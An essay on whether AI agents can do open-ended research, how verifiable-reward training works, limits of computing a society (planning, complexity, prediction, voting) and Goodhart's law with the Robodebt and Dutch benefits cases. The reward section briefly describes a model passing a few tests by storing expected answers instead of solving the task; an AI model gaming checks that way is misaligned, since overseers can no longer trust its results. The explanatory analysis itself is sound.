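In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers no program could score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, further computing power for experiments, and web access. The papers weren't online, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. The researchers who wrote the papers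 had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work as they would any submission.

The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agent had done all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But it tested its ideas on small datasets that it had made up or picked by hand, then presented the failures as findings. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, and it left more than half its model budget unspent.

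The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing findings. So correctly telling an agent that its paper is bad isn't enough to improve the paper if the agent can't work out what to do instead.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now several months old, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

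Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, from October, gives a more favorable picture of a newer model. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

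The two results are compatible. Opus 5.5 is a later model than Opus 4.8, so ordinary progress may explain some of the difference. The tasks were also different. In TasteVal, Claude had to get more out of each experiment on a task someone else had set. In the conference test, the agent also had to decide what would count as an adequate answer, and it repeatedly accepted inadequate ones.

An agent that chooses its own research question does even worse on originality. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a conference workshop but not for a main conference, and rated them low on novelty and generality. Nobody checked these ratings against human reviewers' decisions.

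### Rewards that a model can't fake

Agents do best where a program can check their work, largely because developers now train them that way. The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version works as follows:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with known solutions or coding tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem.
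3. The checking program gives each attempt 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training software compares each attempt with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the model so that better attempts become more likely and worse ones less likely.
5. The improved model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. The model can learn without being shown how to reason, as long as it occasionally succeeds, because training makes whatever worked more common.

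The reward has to come from a check that the model can't pass without solving the problem. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in four attempts out of ten and makes the same mistake in the other six. If it treats its most common answer as correct, training rewards the mistake. After enough rounds, all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, and the model's own measure gives it a perfect score. An outside test can fail too. If a coding task has only three tests, a program can pass by storing the three expected answers without solving the problem.

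*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds this difficulty throughout the field. It says that every method of self-improvement assumes that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". It ranks these signals from formal checkers, such as software that verifies each step of a proof, down to a model's opinion of its own work. The stronger the signal, the more improvement researchers have demonstrated. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make it worse. In one study the survey describes, nine models revised their own literary translations, and the revisions improved style and fluency more than accuracy.

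Chen and colleagues distinguish systems that improve against a fixed outside test from systems that also rewrite the test. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe the first kind, usually with people checking the results. The second kind is closer to what Good imagined. But companies don't publish everything they do, so a survey of papers may miss the most advanced work.

Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same point against predictions of an intelligence explosion. He argues that training with verifiable rewards explains the recent gains in coding and mathematics, and that METR's measurements depend mainly on tasks of this kind. It doesn't follow that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to keep improving themselves. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound is only noise.

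Salvaggio is right about what follows from the measurements. But his comparison fits a model that grades its own work, not one whose code has to pass a real test, because test results provide new information from outside the model. Much of AI research has such tests. Engineers can time a training program, and they can measure how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from this sort of work, in which people scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it. If so, the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe could speed up AI progress substantially, even if AI remained poor at choosing research questions.

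Extending the method to other problems would be harder. A lab can learn within hours whether a program runs faster, but may need years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. The social problems that Rittel and Webber called wicked have no agreed test to train on.

### Telling acceleration from an explosion

METR's estimate, OpenAI's success rates and TasteVal measure different things, but all support the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, at least on well-specified tasks. Nobody has shown that the process sustains itself, which would mean a returns exponent above 1 in the growth equation.

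Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect that, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, AI will reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is a serious reason for concern, although Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. The 2027 forecast also requires AI to take over the judgment it lacked in the conference test.

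The most direct test would be to track the pace of progress for longer, adjusting for changes in staff and chips. Suppose a company's models used to gain 4 points every six months and now gain 8. If the next two gains are also 8, AI has sped up research once, but if they are 10 and 13, each improvement is helping to speed up the next. METR's estimate covers only one year and is consistent with both patterns. The two patterns also differ by only a few points at first, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Researchers need harder tests to tell whether progress has slowed or models have nearly mastered the existing ones.

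A company could measure AI's contribution by randomly assigning some research projects the newest model and others a year-old one, giving both groups the same computing power, and comparing how much each improves the company's algorithms. The result could replace METR's guess of 80 percent. Repeating the experiment with each new model would also show how much research effort rises with each point of capability, and so whether that increase passes Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15 percent.

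The answer depends heavily on this figure. In staff polls, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in March and a twelvefold gain in October. If research effort really tripled in those seven months, and the models gained fewer than about eight points, the loop has already passed the threshold. But it may still be far below the threshold if the staff are as bad at judging their own speed as METR suspects.

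Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the conference test on more papers with each new model, which would show whether the gains are spreading beyond work that a program can check. The companies may already have other measurements. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, and anyone who saw Anthropic's research spending could check whether extra computing power explains as much of the acceleration as Tadepalli thinks.

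## Whether a society can be computed

If AI keeps speeding up its own improvement, a city will have far more intelligence to apply to homelessness. Whether that helps depends on what has kept people from computing a solution so far. Someone who says that a society is "not computable" may mean any of four things:

- No algorithm exists, meaning that no step-by-step procedure gives the right answer in every case.
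- Algorithms exist, but all of them are too slow.
- Nobody can predict the outcome from the data available.
- Nobody can state the goal, so there is no test for a right answer.

Critics often shift from one of these to another. Ito calls societies "unknowable", a claim about prediction, and concludes that more computing power won't solve their problems. But people can solve some problems without predicting much. Morozov objects to "computable solutions", but his main complaint is about goals and would apply even if the calculation took one second. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they show that a computer is fast enough and assume that this removes the other obstacles too.

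### Problems that no algorithm can solve

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof concerns questions with no time limit. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows what this could mean for a simulated society. It is an endless grid of cells that live or die each turn, depending on how many of their eight neighbors are alive. The rules fit into two sentences, yet no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Similarly, there might be no way to tell whether homelessness in a simulated city would ever end. But a council that wants to know about the next ten years can simulate those years and check the result.

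Practical plans also involve a finite number of choices. Twenty households can move into twenty flats in about 2.4 billion billion ways, and a program could in principle check them all, so an algorithm exists, although it is very slow. Critics who say that nobody can compute a society nearly always have one of the other obstacles in mind.

### Hayek and Lange on economic planning

The longest argument about computing a society was over whether a planning board could replace markets. Economists had shown that equations could describe an efficient socialist economy. According to the Polish economist Oskar Lange, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations at once. Lange had answered in the 1930s that a board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply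 and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. By 1967 he thought there was an easier answer, because a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

But Hayek had another objection, which a faster computer doesn't resolve. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he granted that if we had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. But he argued that no single mind ever has all of it. Much of the useful knowledge in an economy is about particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Statistics leave this out because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

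Hayek thought prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin. They don't need to know that the mine closed, and nobody has to survey the whole market.

AI weakens part of this argument. A program can now read every shipper's messages and track each half-empty steamer, so a central office no longer has to lump the ships together. But some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose. A family may not know how much it would pay to live near a grandmother until it has two real rents to compare.

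People also hide what they know. Soviet factory managers understated what their factories could produce to get easier targets. Economists have designed some rules that reward honesty, so the statistician Cosma Shalizi goes too far when he writes, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), that there is no good mathematical way to deal with such lies. In one kind of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A shopkeeper who values a market stall at $900 gains nothing by bidding less, since a lower bid wouldn't reduce what she pays and might lose her the stall. But rules like this work for fairly simple transactions, and nobody has found a set that would keep people honest across a whole economy.

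### Planning twelve million products

Shalizi's essay is mainly about how long the calculation would take if the planners had perfect data and an agreed goal. The method is linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised in 1939 after a plywood producer asked him how to use its machines.

Suppose a workshop has 200 meters of cloth and 180 hours of labor. A blanket takes 4 meters and 2 hours, and a shirt takes 2 meters and 3 hours. If the workshop makes b blankets and s shirts, then 4b + 2s can't exceed 200 and 2b + 3s can't exceed 180. There is always a best plan at one of the corners that these limits create, and apart from making nothing there are three:

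| Plan | Value in shirts if a blanket is worth one | Value in shirts if a blanket is worth three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 blankets | 50 | 150 |
| 60 shirts | 60 | 60 |
| 30 blankets and 40 shirts | 70 | 130 |

The best plan depends on how many shirts a blanket is worth, which the planners have to decide first. The calculation also shows what each resource is worth. If a blanket is worth one shirt, another hour of labor would add a quarter of a shirt to the total, and another meter of cloth would add an eighth. Some Soviet economists hoped to announce these "shadow prices" and let factories buy and sell for themselves. Shalizi wrote in 2012 that, as far as anyone knew, calculating the prices was as hard as calculating the whole plan.

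For a real economy, the best guarantee Shalizi knew of was that the number of steps is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n^2 × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits, such as the supply of cloth, and ε is the error the planners will tolerate. Raising ε from one in a million to one in a thousand only halves the work. The size of the problem matters far more. If m grows in proportion to n, the work grows as n^3.5, so a plan with 1,000 times as many quantities takes about 30 billion times as long.

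The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million different products in the Soviet Union in 1983. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners must treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 places, they must choose 12 billion quantities, and the solution time rises from one second to 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

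At Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months, a dollar now buys more than 1,000 times as much computing power as it did in 2012, which would cut the thousand years to less than one. This comparison is rough because much of the gain comes from using many processors at once. Shalizi warns in his follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that this doesn't easily speed up problems in which everything depends on everything else. But the formula gives enough time for even the hardest cases, and real problems are often easier. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

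The computer scientist Paul Cockshott proposed a much faster method of planning in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990). It starts from a list of what the economy should produce and works out the inputs needed. If each product needs only a few others, the computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of products. Shalizi replies that this only adds up inputs, and that planners would have to repeat it many times to find a good plan. In the workshop, the method would show that 30 blankets and 40 shirts take 200 meters of cloth and 180 hours, but not whether to make them. It also assumes there is only one way to make each product.

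Fixed costs are a more serious difficulty, because linear programming assumes that the thousandth blanket takes the same resources as the first. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, however few passengers it carries, so the planners have to decide whether to run it. A hundred such yes-or-no decisions can combine in about 10^30 ways. Programs rarely have to try every combination, and the kidney-exchange software handles a problem of this kind, but nobody knows a method that is fast for all such problems.

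### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, computer scientists had a standard reason to think that many problems of this kind would always take exponential time. It came from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition contains three statements, at least one of which must be true, such as "Ann gets flat 1, or Bob doesn't get flat 2, or the council repairs flat 3". With 50 yes-or-no facts there are about 10^15 combinations, and each further fact doubles the number.

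In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n facts needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If c were 0.1, every ten additional facts would double the minimum time. Researchers could then show that many other problems were slow to solve if the hypothesis was true.

OpenAI refuted it on October 26, 2026, with an algorithm that its AI had found, and a computer has checked a proof of a slightly weaker result that also refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found on October 16 with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the exponent in OpenAI's time bound as a constant times

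n × log log n / √(log n)

This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes the hypothesis, but the difference is slight. If we leave out the constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million facts and still 0.66n for 2^100 facts.

The algorithm therefore makes no difference in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the algorithm's design that even the faster version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 facts and conditions. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems, which learn from each dead end to avoid similar ones.

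The refutation does remove a reason for pessimism. Suppose an organizer wants to find ten people who all know one another in a town of 1,000. The obvious method is to check every group of ten, and the hypothesis implied that no other method could be much better as the group size grows. That may still be true, but the main reason to believe it is gone. Fortnow adds that the algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them too large.

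The P versus NP problem also remains open. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. If the two classes were the same, finding a plan that meets a list of conditions would be about as tractable as checking one. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't come close to showing that P equals NP.

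Linear programming was already in P, so Shalizi's calculation never depended on the hypothesis. In November, OpenAI found a linear programming algorithm whose number of steps depends only on the number of quantities and limits, not on how large or precise the figures are. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this one of the field's two big open problems. But precision added the least computing time in Shalizi's formula, so removing it would not by itself make a national plan much quicker to compute.

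Fortnow says "we are running out of examples" of practical problems, apart from breaking codes, for which people would still need P to equal NP. If so, slow computation is becoming a weak reason for saying that nobody can compute a society. A council could use a perfect solver to check whether any assignment of 10,000 households to flats meets all its conditions, but the solver could not detect that a household has split up or determine which condition the council should drop if no assignment meets them all.

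### Predicting people's lives

In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues set up a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how well anyone could predict people's lives. The data came from a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Contestants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether it had gone without things such as food or medical care. The organizers gave contestants the outcomes for half the families to train their models and used the rest for testing.

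The organizers published the results of 160 teams in 2020. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² measures squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model that used four variables, three of them facts about the mother at the child's birth, did nearly as well as the best entries.

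The teams' predictions were also more like one another than like what happened, which suggests that the data limited them more than their methods did. When some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they found that some errors came from important events after the last survey, some from events the survey had missed, and some from having too few similar families for a model to learn from. A larger and more detailed study would help with the last two. But no algorithm, however intelligent, could have learned from a nine-year-old's records that a relative would fall ill five years later.

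Richer data produce better predictions for some outcomes. In 2023, researchers in Denmark reported training a model on the health and employment records of millions of people and using it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. With deaths and survivals weighted equally, the model was right about 78 percent of the time. That is impressive, but less useful for individuals than it sounds. If 200 people in 10,000 die, and the model is equally accurate for those who die and those who survive, it flags 156 people who die and 2,156 who survive, so only about 7 percent of the people it flags die.

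Governments often need only totals, which can be much easier to predict than individual outcomes. If 10,000 households each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing their home this year, the city can expect about 100 to do so, and usually between 80 and 120. It can prepare enough shelter beds without knowing who will need them. But the estimate can be badly wrong if something affects everyone at once. If a recession doubles the risk for every household, the city will need about 200 beds, far more than the predicted range.

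Researchers can also ask a language model to answer questions as a particular person would. In 2024 a team led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then matched about 69 percent of their answers to a standard social survey. That is close to the limit for such a test, since the people themselves repeated only about 81 percent of their answers two weeks later.

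The method has worked less well on new questions. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University compared simulated people with their real counterparts in 19 further studies. The correlation between their answers averaged about 0.2, and the simulated people differed from one another less than the real people did. Simulations of groups have looked more promising. GPT-4's predictions of the effects of 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects. A city could use such a model to discard its worst ideas for a leaflet or a benefits form. Newer models may do better. But these studies mostly measured what people say in surveys, and a city also needs to know what people will do when a policy affects their rent.

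### When people respond to the forecast

A prediction about people can fail because they learn of it, or because someone bases a policy on it. The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known version of this argument in 1976. At the time, many economists advised governments on new policies using statistical models of past behavior. Lucas objected that people's behavior depends partly on the policy, so a new policy can make the old patterns disappear.

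Lucas discussed the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment equals 5 percent minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. For years everyone expects 2 percent inflation, so unemployment is 4 percent when inflation is 4 percent, and 3 percent when inflation is 6 percent. An economist who studies those years tells the government that 6 percent inflation will keep unemployment at 3 percent. The government tries it, but workers and employers come to expect 6 percent inflation and set wages accordingly. Unemployment rises to 5 percent, and inflation stays at 6 percent.

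A faster computer with more data from the earlier years would only have estimated the old pattern more precisely. Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and expectations instead, and to work out how people would respond to each policy. A more intelligent system could do this better, particularly if it could also run experiments. The Lucas critique is a reason to distrust predictions based on old patterns, but it doesn't show that people's responses are impossible to predict.

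Like the programmer of the navigation app, a forecaster can allow for people's response to the forecast itself. Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote if the polls showed a tie, but loses half a point for every point the forecast rises above 50, because supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 60, the candidate gets only 55, but a published forecast of 56.7 turns out to be correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast that stays correct after publication exists whenever people's response changes smoothly with the forecast.

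If the police announce which of two streets a burglar will rob tonight, he can read the forecast and rob the other one, so neither announcement can be right. Turing's proof uses the same trick. He supposed that a program could predict whether any program would stop, then described a program that would do the opposite of whatever was predicted for it. The police can avoid the problem by keeping their forecast secret, or by announcing only that each street has an even chance. But the burglar could defy any definite public forecast, however intelligent the forecaster.

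A published forecast can also have more than one right answer. If depositors read that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if they read that it is safe, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would come true, so if depositors trusted an AI system, its forecast would determine whether the bank survived. The forecast's accuracy would not show whether that outcome was a good one.

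### Choosing what to compute

Both Kantorovich and Cockshott avoided the question of what the economy should aim for. Kantorovich often fixed the proportions of goods in advance, such as three shirts for every blanket, and maximized the number of complete sets produced. Cockshott wrote, "We do not concern ourselves with how these plan requirements are arrived at." Shalizi points out that no planner, not even a dictator, could have real preferences among all 12 billion goods. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in the details according to their own values.

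AI could remove much of this labor. It could estimate how each resident would weigh one good against another and fill in details that nobody has time to consider. But disputed goals would still be a problem, even if every estimate was perfect. Suppose a city has money for one project and three equal groups of voters:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Flats | Treatment | Parks |
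| Group 2 | Treatment | Parks | Flats |
| Group 3 | Parks | Flats | Treatment |

Two-thirds of the voters prefer flats to treatment, two-thirds prefer treatment to parks, and two-thirds prefer parks to flats. No project beats both of the others by majority vote, so no computer can find one that does. The city could draw lots, or vote on two projects and then put the winner against the third, but somebody has to choose the rule. With two votes, somebody also has to choose the order, and the project left until last always wins. Markets don't avoid such choices. Shalizi observes that a market responds only to wants that people can pay for, so it gives more weight to the whims of the rich than to the needs of the poor.

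More intelligence helps most when the obstacle is slowness. It can also improve predictions that are limited by a poor model or too little data, but it can't recover information that nobody recorded or make people act as forecast when they would rather defy the forecast. If people still disagree about goals, it can't make one side's answer correct.

Shalizi holds that planning by computer is possible with good data, a clear goal and a limited enough problem, and that computers will be able to plan for larger problems as computing power grows. The kidney exchanges fit this view, which suggests that cities will be able to plan much more by computer than they do now. But a larger plan affects more people, and they are less likely to agree on its goal.

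## Whether optimizing a measure neglects human flourishing

When people can't agree on a goal, officials often settle for something they can count, such as test scores or money saved. Computers are very good at improving these numbers. Critics of reductionism fear that improving them will harm people, and Ito called for a "culture of flourishing" instead. The fear is hard to assess without some account of what flourishing is.

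### Three accounts of flourishing

Aristotle began the *Nicomachean Ethics* by looking for the good that people want for its own sake. Money doesn't qualify, because people want it for what they can do with it. A good flute player is one who plays well, and Aristotle reasoned that a good human life likewise consists in doing well what is distinctive of human beings, which he took to be living by reason. He concluded that flourishing is a whole life of acting with virtues such as courage and justice, though it also takes friends, some money and some luck.

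On this account flourishing is something people do, so nobody can give it to them. Aristotle remarked that the crowns at the Olympic games go to the people who compete, not to the strongest people present. If an AI system settles a quarrel between two neighbors, they may get a fairer result than they would have reached alone, but they have not practiced being fair. Aristotle's argument is weakest where it infers what is good for people from what is distinctive of them. People are also unusually good at lying, and that does not make lying good for them. He also thought that some people were slaves by nature, so a philosopher's idea of human nature can leave people out, as a statistic can.

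The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum instead ask what people are able to do and be, or their capabilities. Someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. For the man housed forty miles from his sister, a count of people housed includes the room he gained but not the choice he lost. Sen wants each society to decide by public debate which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum lists ten, including health, play, ties to other people and control over one's surroundings. She holds that everyone should reach a minimum level of each, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

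Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, wrote a questionnaire to measure flourishing, with two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The Global Flourishing Study, which VanderWeele helps direct, put these questions and many others to about 203,000 people in 22 countries and published its first main results in 2025. Indonesia had the highest average, more than two points above Japan, which had the lowest. Richer countries tended to do better on financial security but worse on meaning.

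These results count against treating national income as a stand-in for flourishing. They can't show that growing richer makes life less meaningful, because the countries also differ in religion, family life and how readily people give extreme answers. Self-reports can also mislead because, as Sen had pointed out, people who have learned to expect little may say they are content with it. In a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, nearly half the widowers but only about one in forty widows said their health was poor or indifferent, although widows were generally more deprived.

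An average can also hide a serious lack. Somebody who scores 10 for happiness, health, meaning and character but 0 for relationships averages 8, which looks like a good life, but Nussbaum would say this person is not flourishing.

### How a measure drives out what it doesn't count

All three accounts give flourishing several parts, and some are much easier to measure than others. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week and spends x hours on skills that a test covers, such as arithmetic, and y hours on skills that it doesn't, such as judging an argument. Suppose also that the value to her pupils is √(xy), so they need both kinds of teaching. The school can see only the test score, which equals x, so it uses the score as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that value.

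| Tested work (hours) | Untested work (hours) | Test score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Up to five hours, the score and the value rise together, so a researcher who studied only teachers in that range would conclude that the test is an excellent measure. Beyond five hours, the score keeps rising while the value falls. If a school rewards only the score and its teachers maximize it, the score ends at 10 and the value at 0.

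Greater capability can make this worse. Suppose software lets the teacher do twenty hours' work in ten. An even split would now give a value of 10. But if the rewards lead her to spend only one of those twenty hours on untested work, the value is √19, or about 4.4, which is less than the 5 she got from an even split without the software.

The example depends on its formula. If the value were the average of x and y, every split would be worth 5, and rewarding test scores would do no harm. So critics need to show that the parts of flourishing can't replace one another. The claim seems right at the extremes, since no salary makes up for having no friends. It is less plausible in the middle, where people often give up an evening with friends to earn overtime pay.

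Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England. He observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Lucas made a similar argument about inflation and unemployment a year later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Beyond optimization*, Foresight Institute and Ava (2026) connect the law with flourishing and warn that optimization becomes dangerous when people no longer know what they are optimizing for. But the school in the example may know exactly what it wants and still have trouble, because it can measure only half of it.

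In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what an employer should do when only part of a job can be measured. In the simplest version of their model, a teacher is willing to work ten hours for a fixed salary and will divide them however the school asks. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, she earns most by spending all ten hours on tested work and none on the rest. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the test measures arithmetic perfectly. Real teachers care about their pupils and wouldn't drop untested work for a small bonus, so the model exaggerates how suddenly effort shifts.

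Effort does shift toward what is measured, though. In 2002 the United States began penalizing schools whose pupils did badly on reading and mathematics tests. Five years later, the Center on Education Policy surveyed school districts and found that 62 percent had given these subjects more time in elementary schools, while 44 percent had cut time for other things, such as science, art or recess. This is good evidence that schools shifted their effort, but not that pupils were harmed. A child who can't read gets little from a science textbook, so some of these schools may have been spending too little time on the tested subjects before.

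### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures disagreed and the person didn't explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and calculated a debt from the result. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

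Suppose a student receives benefits from July to December, earns nothing, and reports this correctly. She then graduates and earns A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June, or A$26,000 in all. The software averages this over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, which gives A$1,000 each. To simplify the rules, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 should get only A$50, so the software calculates that the student was overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a demand for A$5,850, plus a 10 percent penalty, though she owes nothing. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the official inquiry notes that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

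The student could get the debt removed by proving what she earned, but the claims went back up to five years, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview, which describes how officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials, only about 40 percent of people made contact.

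According to China Daily (2025), the government wrongly claimed A$1.7 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them before the Federal Court declared the scheme unlawful in 2019. The inquiry found that the scheme had contributed to several suicides. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. This brings repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt* (2025). That is more than the A$1.7 billion the government had expected to save over five years from the whole package of measures that included Robodebt, so the scheme failed even to save money.

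Most of the fault lay with policy. The calculation was a division, and a lawyer in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". Officials had also run a manual version in 2015 that used the same averaging when people didn't respond, so the error could occur without a computer. The department had evidence that averaging was inaccurate. Its own analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the ones staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Government lawyers had warned in the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that the way of assessing income would not change.

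Some of this was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people it examined had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials in another department while the proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017. The report cleared the other four of corruption.

Automation mattered because it removed the people who would have noticed mistakes. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, checking each one and asking employers for details. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 cases from three tax years, about fourteen times as many per year. A researcher in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* argues that the fault lay in people's judgment of what the machine could do, not in the machine. Strategic Analysis Australia's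 *Robo debt and digital government* holds that the policy and the technology that carried it out are inseparable. Both are partly right. Officials chose a false assumption, but they could afford to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people only because software made each demand cheap.

Better computing has since removed this particular error. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, and the benefits agency uses those reports, so it has much less need to guess. But a more intelligent system in 2015 would probably have produced the same advice the department had already received from its own staff and lawyers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended publishing the rules that such systems follow, giving people a clear way to challenge decisions, and creating a body to audit the systems.

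### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents an allowance toward childcare. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it demanded money back from tens of thousands of them, often after accusing them of fraud on little evidence. The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many lost homes, jobs or marriages.

An all-or-nothing rule ruined families. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €8,000, and a mother could prove only €9,500 of the payments. If the tax office had reduced the allowance in proportion, she would have had to repay €400, but it claimed back all €8,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

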